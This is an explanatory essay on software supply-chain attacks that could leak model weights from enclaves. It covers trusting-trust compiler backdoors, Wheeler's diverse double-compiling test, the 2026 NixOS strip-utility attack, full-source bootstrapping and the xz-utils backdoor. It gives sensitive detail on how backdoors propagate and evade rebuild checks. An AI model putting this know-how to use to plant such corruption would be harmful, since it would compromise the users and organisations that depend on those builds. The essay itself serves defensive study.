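XcodeGhost did not copy itself into compilers built from clean source. A developer who deleted the altered copy, installed Apple's version and rebuilt the app would get a clean app. Checking the altered installer's digital signature was enough to reveal the extra files. An enclave team can defend against such an attack by getting its tools from the vendor and verifying them before use. That check would not have exposed Thompson's compiler if the vendor had unknowingly built and signed it with the backdoor.

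In 2019, the security company Kaspersky Lab disclosed a more targeted case, Operation ShadowHammer. According to Wheeler, the attackers altered the development software at at least three game companies so that it included a tampered library in the finished programs. This attack also required no self-copying. Wheeler does repeat one unverified anecdote, from a programmer named Mike Stute, about a self-reproducing compiler outside Bell Labs. In the story, which closely resembles Thompson's example, a former graduate student had corrupted a university's compiler and login program.

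In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), Cox argues that attackers don't need a backdoor as sophisticated as Thompson's because there are far easier ways in, such as offering to help an overworked maintainer. That is a good reason for most companies to fix other weaknesses first, but it is less reassuring for a company whose enclaves hold valuable weights and which has already closed the easier routes. Thompson's backdoor took only 99 lines of code, so the main obstacle is probably getting a corrupted compiler installed, not writing one.

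### Why matching rebuilds can share a backdoor

Suppose a model owner, a customer and an outside auditor each rebuild the loader from reviewed source. The build instructions name an exact compiler and give its hash. All three download that compiler, confirm the hash and build the loader on their own machines. If the compiler is a corrupted version T′ that recognises the loader, each of them gets

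m′ = H(build(S, D, T′)).

The measurements match, so the team approves a loader that leaks the weight key. The comparison rules out tampering on any one machine, but the leak comes from a file that all three machines share.

If a cautious auditor first recompiles the compiler from its clean source using T′, the result is T′ again, with the same hash, as in Cox's experiment. An attested build with T′ in its image has the same problem.

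Extra rebuilders add little if they all use the same compiler. Imagine that any given supplier's compiler has a 1% chance of containing this backdoor. If three rebuilders use compilers from three suppliers, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three are corrupt is

0.01³ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. If all three download the same file, the chance is still 1%, and it would be 1% with a hundred rebuilders. Real suppliers fall somewhere in between because they share code and tools. Wheeler makes this point about a small C compiler that developers had rebuilt identically on three Linux distributions. The match increased confidence only to a limited extent, he writes, because the three systems were so similar.

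The usual way of fixing a failed rebuild can hide the attack. Rebuilders may have to copy the developers' build environment to get a match, as with Gramine. A rebuilder who gets a different measurement with a clean compiler may therefore assume they used the wrong tools, install the official compiler and get m′. To avoid this, a team should investigate why the first result differed before accepting the second, and should keep both compilers for comparison.

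## Wheeler's test of a compiler with a second compiler

Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to rebuild the official compiler instead of the loader. Rebuilding the loader would not reveal whether the official compiler is corrupt, because two honest compilers normally produce different programs from the same source. The programmer Henry Spencer described the idea briefly in a 1998 post. David A. Wheeler named it, published a paper on it in 2005 and developed it fully in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009).

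### The two stages

Let C be the compiler under test, for example the finished compiler a team has pinned for its loader, and let s be C's source code. C's developers built it with an earlier compiler, its parent, whose source code is p. The tester also needs a second compiler, X, from somewhere else.

In stage one, X compiles the parent's source. In stage two, the resulting program compiles the source of C:

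C₁ = X(p)  and  C₂ = C₁(s).

The tester then compares C₂ with C bit for bit.

C₁ will almost certainly differ from the parent that C's developers used, because X chooses different machine instructions, and it may run on a different kind of processor. But both programs implement p, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Similarly, two compilers will turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into two different files, and both files will print 4. A compiler's output is the file it writes, so if C₁ and the original parent produce the same output, they write the same file when they compile s, and C₂ must equal an uncorrupted C.

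When Schneier described the 2005 paper on his blog, several commenters objected that two compilers never produce identical code. One withdrew the objection after noticing that the test compiles twice.

Many compilers are their own parents. Their suppliers compile the source once, then compile it again with the result, so that the released compiler benefits from its own latest improvements. For these compilers p = s, so both stages compile the same source. The 2005 paper covered only such compilers, and the dissertation extended the test to the rest.

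### A toy compiler, clean and corrupted

Suppose that a compiler is its own parent and that its source has 100 statements. The compiler turns each statement into 3 bytes of machine code, while X uses 5. A self-copying backdoor like Thompson's adds 40 bytes.

| Step | C is clean | C is corrupted | C and X are corrupted alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of C | 300 bytes | 340 bytes | 340 bytes |
| C compiles s | 300 bytes, same as C | 340 bytes, same as C | 340 bytes, same as C |
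| Stage one: X compiles s | 500 bytes | 500 bytes | over 500 bytes |
| Stage two: C₁ compiles s | 300 bytes | 300 bytes | 340 bytes |
| C₂ compared with C | match | mismatch | match |

C₁ takes up 500 bytes because X compiled it. But C₁ emits 3 bytes for each statement, as s specifies, so when C is clean, C₁ compiles s into the same 300 bytes as C.

Like Thompson's compiler, the corrupted C reproduces itself from clean source. Because X has no backdoor, C₁ is clean, and so is C₂, which therefore lacks the 40 extra bytes in C. A real attacker might keep the file the same size, but that wouldn't help, since the tester compares every byte.

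The last column shows when the test fails. X recognises s and inserts the same backdoor, which C₁ then passes on to C₂. The two backdoors must have exactly the same effect on C₂, because any difference would cause a mismatch.

Other accounts of the test weaken it by changing what the tester compares. In Schneier's version, the tester also compiles s twice starting with C, and compares that result with C₂. This exposes a backdoor that copies itself, but one that doesn't would vanish when C was recompiled, and the results would match. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (Silva and Pereira, 2025) describes a test in which the two rebuilt compilers each compile some test program. A corrupted compiler that alters only login and itself would pass unless the tester happened to choose login or the compiler as the test program. Wheeler compares C₂ with the original file, which contains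 the backdoor whatever triggers it.

### What Wheeler proved

Wheeler proved three theorems with an automated theorem prover and had a separate program check each step. The main one is

if C₂ = C, then C corresponds exactly to s,

meaning that C does what its source specifies and nothing else. It assumes that X compiles p correctly, and that a correctly compiled p in turn compiles s correctly. X can be full of bugs, or even have backdoors of its own, as long as none of them affects how it compiles p.

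This theorem would be of little use if untampered compilers usually failed the test. Wheeler also proved that C₂ always equals C under normal conditions, chiefly that C came from p and s as its developers claim. The remaining theorem makes one of those conditions easier to confirm when the developers built the parent with a still earlier compiler.

In practice, the tester has to make sure of four things.

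The parent compiler has to be deterministic, giving the same output every time it compiles s. Random numbers, memory addresses and the order in which parallel tasks finish can all make the output vary. Silva and Pereira list determinism among the test's assumptions, but in Wheeler's proof only the theorem about honest compilers needs it. Nondeterminism can cause a false alarm, but it doesn't help a corrupt compiler pass.

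The parent's source must also behave the same way whichever compiler translates it. Programming languages leave some choices to the compiler. The C standard, for instance, guarantees only that an ordinary integer can hold 16-bit values, so a program that relies on larger ones may behave differently when compiled with another compiler. If p relies on a particular choice, X must make that choice.

X must not carry the same corruption as C. Testers cannot establish this by calculation, so they have to argue for it from X's origin.

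Finally, the test environment must be trustworthy, including the programs that copy and compare the files. A subverted operating system could show the tester a clean copy of the compiler while running another. Wheeler advises testers to shut down a suspect system and read the compiler directly from that system's storage, and to run the test on an isolated machine.

The formal proof shows that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that they hold for a particular compiler on a particular machine. To defeat the test, an attacker would need at least one of them to be false.

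### TinyCC, a corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC

Wheeler first tried the test on TinyCC, a small C compiler by Fabrice Bellard, with GCC as the second compiler. The results did not match, even though he had built the copy of TinyCC himself and had good reason to think it was clean.

After a long search, Wheeler found two causes of the mismatch. TinyCC mishandled the sign of some 8-bit numbers, so a copy compiled by TinyCC produced longer instructions than one compiled by GCC. It also stored certain 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces and never set the last two bytes, which kept whatever was already in memory. Both bugs were accidental, and the first was already on TinyCC's own list of known bugs. Once Wheeler had worked around them, the two compilers were identical.

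To test the method on a known attack, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both compiled an ordinary mathematical function into the same code, and each could reproduce itself from the clean source, but their output differed when they compiled a program called login. Diverse double-compiling, with an ordinary Lisp system as X, reproduced the correct compiler exactly and gave a mismatch for the corrupted one. The corrupted compiler's extra code referred to login, so anyone who looked at the differences could immediately tell they were deliberate.

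Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method worked at scale. He and a colleague had wanted to check the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built that copy, so Wheeler built GCC 3.0.4 himself and used Intel's C compiler as X. He chose this old version partly because Intel's compiler stopped with errors on three newer ones.

The first results differed again. GCC stored the path of its build folder in the finished program, so both builds had to use the same path. Its build scripts also relied on an outdated form of a standard command. The last cause was much harder to find. GCC's documentation described a final stage that rebuilt the whole compiler, but the scripts skipped one library in that stage, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two compilers. When Wheeler forced the scripts to rebuild the library, the results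 matched bit for bit.

These demonstrations are good evidence that the test works on a large compiler, but weaker evidence of how well it would work against a real attacker, because the only corrupted compiler was a small one whose backdoor Wheeler knew about. He had also built the tested copies of TinyCC and GCC himself, so the results do not show whether the copies other people used were corrupted.

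Wheeler's GCC test covered only the main C compiler and left out the assembler, linker and other tools that GCC needs. The attack in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* works through such a tool. A tester can include these tools, or even the whole operating system, by treating them as part of the compiler. The tester then needs the source code of everything included and has to track down many more harmless differences.

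### Use since 2009

*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes the first public use of the test that Wheeler knows of, apart from his own. The developers of GNU Mes, a project that supplies a starting point for building an entire operating system from source, rebuilt its small C compiler on three Linux distributions. They used three major versions of GCC, and later TinyCC, and got the same file each time.

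Most of the other work has been academic. In 2018, Yrjan Skrimstad of the University of Oslo planted a self-copying backdoor in the Go compiler and used the test to detect it, with three starting compilers instead of two. Niklas Rosencrantz did something similar in his 2023 master's thesis, for a hypothetical theft of Bitcoin. The most recent related work listed on Wheeler's page is from January 2026. It is Laurent Huberdeau's reproducible C toolchain, which starts from a standard command shell instead of an existing compiler.

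Explaining mismatches takes work, which is one likely reason for the slow uptake. It has become easier since developers in the reproducible-builds movement wrote diffoscope, a program for comparing files in detail, which Wheeler wishes he had had.

### Finding an independent compiler

The test relies on a second compiler to check the first, and Silva and Pereira point out that the backdoor may survive if both are compromised.

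An attacker can defeat the test by subverting both compilers, but this is much harder than subverting one. Schneier points out that the defender needs a trustworthy compiler but doesn't have to know which one it is. If either compiler is clean, corruption in the other will show up as a mismatch. The defender can also choose the second compiler years after the attack, or repeat the test with several compilers, and the attacker must already have put a matching backdoor into every one of them.

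Wheeler suggests several ways to make X more independent:

- Use a compiler with no shared code, and ideally one that no version of C has ever compiled.
- Use a compiler older than C, from original media that nobody could have altered since. Its authors could hardly have prepared an attack on a program that did not exist.
- Run the test on a different processor and operating system.
- Rewrite parts of the source without changing what it does, for instance by renaming and reordering things, so that a backdoor is less likely to recognise it.

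It is harder to find a second compiler with no shared ancestry than one with no shared code. Clang is the natural choice of second compiler for GCC, but before Clang could compile itself, its developers had to build it with another compiler, usually GCC. A backdoor in GCC would have had to recognise Clang in its early years to spread to it, which seems unlikely, but the two compilers are not fully independent.

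A defender can also write a new compiler for this test. It can be slow and produce slow programs, and it needs to support only the parts of the language that p uses. A company could keep it secret so that outsiders could not target it. An insider might still know about it, so the people who maintain the official compiler should not also choose and store X.

AI coding agents greatly reduce the work of writing a second compiler. An AI-written compiler might well repeat mistakes from the compilers its model was trained on, and Wheeler discusses a similar worry. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers who worked separately from the same specification often wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. Shared mistakes matter less here, because a self-copying backdoor takes deliberate programming and is very unlikely to arise twice by accident. A bigger problem is that someone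 has to compile the new compiler, and if they use GCC, a corrupt GCC could tamper with the compiler meant to test it. They should use an unrelated compiler, and someone should read the new source, which is manageable if the compiler is small.

A team that trusts X still has reasons not to use it for every build. X may be far too slow or limited, and the team would again rely on a single compiler that nothing checks.

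### What the result proves

A mismatch proves only that at least one assumption is false. C may have a backdoor, or the tester may have used the wrong folder name. Both uncompromised C compilers in Wheeler's demonstrations failed the test at first, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of an attack, as it was for the enclaves that Wilde and colleagues tried to rebuild. A mismatch is much stronger evidence once the team has got an earlier release to match, because it must come from something that changed since then.

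A match is more informative, but it shows only that C corresponds to its source. If the source contains a harmful function, C will contain it too. In 2016, users discovered that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2 was quietly inserting calls into compiled programs to report on their use. Wheeler gives this as an example of what the test would not typically detect. The test does let reviewers read source code instead of machine code.

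Reviewers also have to read the parent compiler's source, p. If p contains a backdoor, X will compile it faithfully in stage one, and C₁ can then insert the same corruption into C₂ that the original parent inserted into C. The two files then match because both are corrupted, even though s is clean.

Wheeler describes a related "pop-up" attack, in which someone with access to a compiler's repository adds self-copying code to one release and removes it from the next. Reviewers who read only the releases before and after will find nothing, but the later compiler may be corrupt because the bad release built it. The safest defence is to test every release before anyone uses it as a compiler.

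An enclave team that pins one compiler for its loader needs to test that compiler only once and record the hashes of the tested file and its source. Every later build with the same file, including attested builds, benefits from that test.

### Verified compilers

A different approach is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a computer-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code specifies. As Silva and Pereira note, this does not make CompCert's own binary trustworthy. The proof covers CompCert's source code, which still has to be compiled.

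CakeML, a verified compiler for a dialect of the language ML, closes most of this gap. Its developers proved the compiler correct in the HOL4 theorem prover, then used HOL4 to derive by logical inference the machine code that the compiler produces when it compiles itself. The derivation also yields a theorem that this exact code implements the compiler. No ordinary compiler translated CakeML's source, so none had the usual opportunity to insert a backdoor.

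The proof still requires some trust. HOL4 is itself compiled, and a corrupt copy could in principle accept a false theorem or write out a different file. The proof also depends on an accurate description of the processor, and the linker and operating system must not be compromised. Still, an attacker would need to have foreseen this use of a theorem prover and falsified its results undetected, which is much harder than altering a compiler's output.

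CakeML compiles only its own dialect of ML, so a team whose loader is written in Python, C++ and Rust can't use it without rewriting the loader and most of its libraries.

Silva and Pereira propose to check each compiled program instead of the compiler. Their method turns a program into a number. Each position in the program gets a prime, and the element at that position determines the exponent. If the codes for a, + and b are 4, 3 and 7, the expression a + b becomes

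2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 33,750,000.

Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, so a different sequence gives a different number. The method calculates one number from the source and another from the compiled program, and the two match only if the compiler has added and omitted nothing. Their compiler, Charon, handles a small subset of C and can't optimise the compiled code, because that would break the correspondence. They tried it on 20 small programs. Charon is far from able to build an enclave's loader, but they suggest it could serve as one of the compilers in Wheeler's test.

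### GPU compilers with closed source

GPU code also handles unencrypted weights, and separate compilers produce that code. For NVIDIA's GPUs, a program called ptxas performs the last step of compilation, translating intermediate code into machine code. NVIDIA distributes ptxas only as a binary. Clang can replace the earlier steps but still needs ptxas. NVIDIA's driver can also do the translation when a program starts, in which case the GPU's machine code doesn't exist until after the enclave's launch measurement.

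Outsiders can't apply diverse double-compiling to ptxas, because both stages require its source code, which they don't have. There is no shortage of suitable second compilers, because ptxas runs on an ordinary processor and they wouldn't have to produce GPU code. If ptxas is written in C++, as seems likely, any C++ compiler able to build it would do.

NVIDIA could therefore run the test itself or let someone else run it in confidence. Wheeler proposes that widely trusted organisations could test important compilers and publish the hashes of those that pass, and notes that the source would not have to be public. A large AI company might be able to make such a test a condition of buying the chips. AMD publishes the source of its GPU compiler, so its customers could attempt the test without asking AMD.

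An honest supplier can ship a corrupt tool, as SolarWinds did, so a model owner who already has to trust NVIDIA's hardware to use its enclaves still has reason to worry about its compiler. NVIDIA also supplies important mathematical libraries in compiled form, and even a clean ptxas would not show whether somebody had tampered with them before release.

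## The 2026 attack on NixOS through the strip utility

Most published tests with Wheeler's method have covered only a compiler, though other programs also change the files that a compiler produces. In July 2026, Julien Malka and four colleagues demonstrated a trusting-trust attack through one such program, the strip utility. Their paper, *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, describes the attack on NixOS, a Linux distribution that builds its packages with Nix.

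The attack corrupted strip, a tool that removes information a finished program doesn't need to run, such as the names of its functions. Strip doesn't read source code or compile anything. NixOS runs it by default on each newly built package, so it can rewrite almost every program in the distribution.

Thompson said in his lecture that he could have picked any program that handles other programs. Malka and colleagues believe theirs is the first documented attack of this kind to work from start to finish through a tool that isn't a compiler.

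### The bootstrap seed

A distribution builds its packages with a compiler, a linker and other tools. Those tools are packages too, so the first ones must be built with a set of ready-made programs, called the bootstrap seed. In the version of NixOS that the researchers attacked, the seed held roughly twenty programs, including a C compiler, a shell and strip. NixOS rebuilt these tools from source in several stages, each using tools from earlier stages.

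According to a comment in the build files of Nixpkgs, the collection of build recipes behind NixOS, the final build environment must not contain or refer to any file from the seed. It also must not contain anything that the seed's compiler, assembler or linker directly produced. The attack satisfies these rules. The original strip is gone by the last stage, but it has already modified its replacement.

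### How strip passes on the corruption

The researchers assumed that an attacker could replace one program in the seed but not change any package's source or recipe. Such an attacker might break into the system that produces or publishes the seed, make an authorised update, or persuade the maintainers to accept a bad one.

A tool can then carry the corruption forward if it meets three conditions:

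- The distribution uses a ready-made copy of the tool before building the tool from source.
- An old copy of the tool modifies the new copy.
- The new copy later does the same job in its turn.

Let K₀ be the strip in the seed and u the source code of strip. Each new copy goes through the compiler and then through the previous strip:

K₁ = K₀(compile(u)),  K₂ = K₁(compile(u)),

and so on. If K₀ is corrupted, it can corrupt K₁, which can corrupt K₂, even though u is clean and the compiler is honest.

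Rewriting the source code could accidentally break Thompson's attack, but not this one, because the corrupted strip works on compiled files. The programming language also matters little, because strip processes programs written in Rust or Go as well as the C programs that a corrupt C compiler would affect.

### What the altered seed did to the installer

Malka and colleagues used the altered seed to build NixOS's graphical installer, which contains a complete desktop system with 1,199 package outputs. Every package built successfully. Their harmless payload printed a fixed message when an affected program ran.

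The installer had 3,799 programs that a user could start, and the researchers could run 3,791 of them from the command line. All of those printed the message except Firefox, whose build recipe disables strip.

The researchers also ran NixOS's functional tests for the graphical installer, which start a full virtual machine and imitate a user opening applications or installing the system, and none failed. As with SolarWinds' Orion, the programs still did everything their developers had intended. A payload that did more than print a line would have more chances to break something, so a real attack might fail some of these tests.

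The experiment starts after the hardest step, getting the altered program into the seed, so it doesn't show how difficult that step would be. The prototype also worked on only one family of processors and didn't affect shared libraries, the files of code that several programs use together. The researchers regard these restrictions as simplifications rather than fundamental limits. The attack may not transfer directly to other distributions, which bootstrap differently and may not run strip by default. The prototype was deliberately easy to detect, so it doesn't show how long a serious attack would last.

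### Other tools that meet the conditions

Turning strip off, as Firefox does, protects a program from a corrupt strip but not from other corrupt tools. The researchers examined nearly forty utilities that NixOS's standard build steps call directly and found that one more, patchelf, met all three conditions. Patchelf changes where a finished program looks for its libraries.

| Tool | Normal job | In use before it is built from source | Old copy modifies new copy | New copy repeats this |
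|---|---|---|---|---|
| strip | Removes unneeded information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patchelf | Adjusts library paths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| install, cp | Copy files into place | Yes | Depends on package | Depends on package |
| make | Runs build commands | Yes | No | No |
| sed, tar | Edit text, handle archives | Yes | No | No |

The copying tools are plausible candidates because a package's installation commands often use them to put new programs in place. The search left out tools that only a package's own build scripts call, so there may be other candidates.

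### Why double-compiling and rebuilding miss it

Suppose a tester applies diverse double-compiling to a NixOS compiler but uses the distribution's corrupted strip, K′, to finish both versions. Let C₀ be the original parent compiler, C₁ the parent that the tester rebuilt with an independent compiler, and s the source of the compiler under test. The tester compares

K′(C₀(s))  with  K′(C₁(s)).

The two parents implement the same source, so they produce the same file. K′ then alters both copies identically, and the test reports a match. Malka and colleagues conclude that the method replaces the compiler but not strip, and so misses their attack.

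That is true of the narrow test, but Wheeler's method allows a wider one that includes strip. The tester could build strip from source on an unrelated system, with that system's own compiler and strip, and use the new strip on the second version. The official file would then contain the corruption but the rebuilt one would not, so the attack is a good reason to widen the test.

Independent rebuilders miss the attack because Nix pins the seed by its hash, so they all start with the same `strip` and reproduce the corruption bit for bit. They would miss a corrupt compiler they all shared for the same reason.

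Replacing the seed may not help. Under Nixpkgs' instructions, the project's own build server produces new seed files, which maintainers then upload, so a corrupted strip could modify the strip in the next seed. A 2024 NixOS forum thread, *Bootstrap-files updates amplify exploit of any package into exploit of every package*, warned about this kind of spread. One participant suggested requiring at least three members of one team to approve any change to the seed. This would make it harder for one insider to swap a file, but the approvers could not tell from a matching rebuild whether the tools that built the seed were corrupted.

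### Building up from 357 bytes

A 2019 message on Openwall's security mailing list had pointed out that reproducible builds don't solve attacks on the toolchain but bootstrappable builds can. A system is bootstrappable if it doesn't depend on ready-made programs that nobody can build from source. In practice, developers try to make the seed, the set of binaries the build starts from, small enough for a person to check in full.

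GNU Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution similar to NixOS, was the first distribution to achieve this. Its seed was once about 250 MB, which Guix's manual calls next to impossible to audit. The developers reduced it in steps, and in 2023 Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced that a graph of more than 22,000 packages now started from a 357-byte program.

The difference is easier to appreciate as reading time. At one byte per second without a break, a reader would need:

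| Guix seed | Size | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 250 MB | 7.9 years |
| After the first reduction | 120 MB | 3.8 years |
| After the second reduction | 60 MB | 1.9 years |
| Full-source bootstrap | 357 bytes | 6 minutes |

The 357-byte program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the bytes they stand for. Its own source lists the program's bytes in hexadecimal, with comments that explain each instruction, so anyone can compare the program with its source by eye. This is why Guix counts the seed as source code.

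From there, each tool builds a slightly more capable one. hex0 builds hex1, followed by a series of simple assemblers and then M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, which has a core of about 5,000 lines of simple C and comes with a fuller C compiler. Mes builds TinyCC, the small compiler on which Wheeler first tried his test. TinyCC leads to a GCC from the 2.95 series, then to newer versions and the rest of the system.

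The strip attack fails here because it needs a corrupt strip in the seed, and this seed has no strip. The first copy of strip is built from source with tools that are also built from source. An attacker would have to corrupt one of those sources, where a reviewer could find the change, or something outside the chain.

### What the full-source bootstrap costs

Bootstrapping depends on old software that primitive tools can still compile. GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8, and the standard GNU C library has required Python since 2018, so recent versions of either can't come early in the chain. Guix therefore keeps old releases for the intermediate steps. New processors make this harder. GCC gained support for RISC-V, an open processor design, only after it had begun to require C++, so volunteers had to add that support to an older version.

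In January 2026, Nixpkgs still started its Rust and Go compilers from prebuilt binaries, as its developers acknowledged in the chat log *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (NixOS, 2026). A separate compiler, mrustc, could build Rust 1.74 without an existing Rust compiler, but reaching the current version would have meant building about 20 releases in order. One developer worried that such a chain would grow indefinitely and make rebuilds too resource-intensive. The prebuilt binaries matter for a loader written in Rust because a full-source bootstrap of the C tools doesn't reveal corruption in a downloaded Rust compiler.

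### What the small seed still leaves to trust

When it launched, Guix's bootstrap relied not only on the 357 bytes but also on a 25 MiB prebuilt program called Guile, which ran the first builds. Reading Guile at one byte per second would take ten months. The developers said they wanted to remove it.

According to NixOS's developers, their bootstrap still needed more than the tiny seed. It also relied on the hardware and its firmware, a running Linux kernel, and Nix or an equivalent program to carry out the builds. Any of these could interfere with the output, so an attacker can target them instead of the seed, which is easy to check because it is small.

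*Trusting trust*, by the defence technology company Helsing, describes the company's byte-by-byte audit of the 256-byte version of the seed that it used with Nixpkgs. The auditors made 121 checks and found no failures. They also compared the early tools with separate versions of the same programs in other notations, and recorded minor faults, such as assemblers that fail silently when an input file is missing.

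Helsing overstates its result when it writes that a self-copying compiler backdoor has nowhere to hide in this chain. The company built its copy of Nix with an ordinary compiler that it had not bootstrapped, and it acknowledges that a backdoor there could in principle falsify the build. It proposes rebuilding Nix inside the audited environment and comparing the two copies. It also recommends repeating the audit on independent systems, which would make a shared backdoor in the kernel or operating system much less likely.

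A bachelor's thesis, *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, goes further and builds a whole NixOS installation from source, including Nix itself. It uses live-bootstrap, which also builds a Linux kernel. The thesis's author described the work as a proof of concept that wasn't ready to merge into Nixpkgs. Even this approach requires trusting the processor, but a team that runs enclaves has to do that anyway.

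### Enclave images built with Nix

Nix suits enclave images because it pins every input. Trail of Bits, a security firm, packaged Intel's SGX development kit for Nix so that anyone could rebuild an enclave and check it against its source (*Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves*, 2024). Such a rebuild would not have exposed a corrupted strip utility in the seed, because all the rebuilders shared that seed.

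Newer versions of Nixpkgs are better protected. On 28 January 2026, its developers merged a full-source bootstrap for x86 processors, such as Intel's and AMD's. According to NixOS's chat log, they also deleted the old seed files for those processors. The change would take effect after the project's usual staging cycle. The attack paper appeared about six months after the merge but tested a version that still had the old seed.

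Enclave teams may keep that old seed longer than most users. A team that pinned Nixpkgs in 2025 to keep its loader's measurement stable still builds from it, regardless of later changes to Nixpkgs. ARM support also lagged behind. The Nixpkgs developer Tristan Ross refreshed the ready-made ARM seed in January 2026, and the discussion thread for *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* described work on a full-source bootstrap for ARM as very experimental.

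Updating Nixpkgs is not enough if nobody runs the new bootstrap. Slides for *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS* explain that Nix can download packages that a server has already built. This saves time, but the team then relies on the server's builds. The owner of a secret model should build its loader's tools from the small seed at least once, with downloads of prebuilt packages turned off, and compare the results with the server's copies. It should repeat this whenever it pins a new version.

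### StageX

At least one enclave operator, Turnkey, already builds everything this way. Turnkey protects cryptocurrency keys in enclaves. It first used Debian packages but found them difficult to archive and often out of date. Brousseau explains in *Reproducible builds made easy* why the company moved to StageX, a small Linux distribution for building container images. StageX follows Guix's route from hex0 to GCC. It also builds Go through a short chain of older versions, and Rust through mrustc and each successive release. The current StageX documentation gives the seed's size as 181 bytes.

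StageX also requires at least two people to sign each package. Brousseau rejected Nix partly because it doesn't require contributors to sign their work, and Guix because it doesn't require several signatures on each package. In their talk *StageX*, Grove and Vick (2026) summed up the aim as "No trust in a single human or computer". For an AI company worried about insiders, the signing requirement is an advantage over a small seed alone, since one maintainer with a corrupted machine can't publish a package unaided. Turnkey helped fund StageX, so its comparison with other distributions is not neutral.

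Building everything from source and Wheeler's test both defend against Thompson's attack, although StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* calls the first the only defence. The two work well together. A team can bootstrap a compiler from the small seed and use it as the independent compiler in the test, or use the test to check a compiler whose bootstrap would take too long to repeat.

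Neither method covers everything in an AI company's loader. StageX says it uses no precompiled programs at any stage, but a loader that needs NVIDIA's closed-source GPU compiler or libraries has to include them as precompiled files.

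## The xz-utils backdoor

A full-source bootstrap removes hidden corruption from the tools, but it still compiles whatever is in the source code. In 2024, after helping to maintain XZ Utils for more than two years, an attacker known as Jia Tan put a backdoor into two of its releases. This is the best-documented case of a patient outsider subverting a project. XZ Utils is a free set of compression programs used throughout Linux, and NixOS builds it during its bootstrap.

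### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. According to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. More patches followed, and Collin started accepting them in February 2022.

That April, somebody called Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work. In May, somebody called Dennis Ens joined in, and both pressed Collin to hand the project to someone else. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues limited how much he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the email addresses in this campaign never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, so Cox thinks they were probably fake.

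By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes directly into the xz repository. In 2023 Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source programs, to stop testing a feature that the backdoor later used. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a bot labelled the request as ready to merge because it came from an xz maintainer.

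Very little of Jia Tan's work was malicious. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's commits, messages and GitHub activity, and counted eight malicious commits in 2.6 years. Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than program code, which earned credit without attracting much scrutiny. Przymus and Durieux date some events differently from Cox. For example, they put the first malicious commit in January 2024, a month earlier than he does.

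### Two releases and a slow login

According to Cox, Jia Tan added the hidden code to the repository on 23 February 2024. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day, and Debian added it to its development version two days later. Jia Tan lobbied Fedora and later Ubuntu to adopt the new releases, and an apparently fictitious contributor lobbied Debian to do the same.

A bug in the backdoor triggered errors in Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory faults, and Linux developers started to investigate. On 9 March Jia Tan released version 5.6.1, which contained a repaired backdoor and a misleading explanation of the fix. Anyone who had skipped 5.6.0 to wait for the first round of corrections would have installed the repaired backdoor.

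Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who develops the PostgreSQL database, noticed that SSH logins to his Debian test machines were using too much processor time. SSH is the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the corrupt library and 0.3 seconds without it. He had also seen the Valgrind errors. He traced the delay to liblzma, the library in XZ Utils, and suspected Debian's package before finding the cause in the project's own releases. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

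The backdoored versions had mostly reached only test and development editions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. But the discovery took 34 days and owed a lot to luck. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, might not have looked if the backdoor had been half a second faster.

### A payload in the repository and a script in the archive

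Open-source projects usually publish each release as an archive, a compressed file of source code. GitHub generates one from the repository. Many maintainers also make their own, adding ready-made build scripts and manuals so that users need fewer tools to compile the program. The maintainers' archives differ from the repository for good reasons, and few people check the differences.

Jia Tan divided the backdoor between the source repository and the release archives. The compiled payload was in the repository among binary test files. A compression library needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and people can't read such files the way they read source code. The build script that activated the payload was only in the archives that Jia Tan made and signed. It added the payload to the library only during package builds for certain Linux distributions.

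The SSH server doesn't use liblzma itself, and its developers never chose to depend on XZ Utils. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify the server to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops Linux services, and systemd's library loaded liblzma. This brought the corrupt library into the SSH server, where it let the holder of a particular secret key run commands without logging in.

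### What each check would have seen

Let R be the source in the repository and A the source in the release archive. Reviewers read R, while most distributions compiled A. The usual checks would have given these results:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Review of the repository | New binary test files, but no code that activates them |
| Comparison of the files in A and R | An altered script among many legitimate differences |
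| Reproducible build from A | A match, with the backdoor in both copies |
| Attested build from A | An accurate statement about a library with a backdoor |
| Build from A compared with build from R | A mismatch, if the backdoor activates in that build |
| Any honest build from R | A library without the backdoor |

Freund points out that no test in version 5.6.0 used the new test files, so a very careful reviewer of the repository might still have been suspicious.

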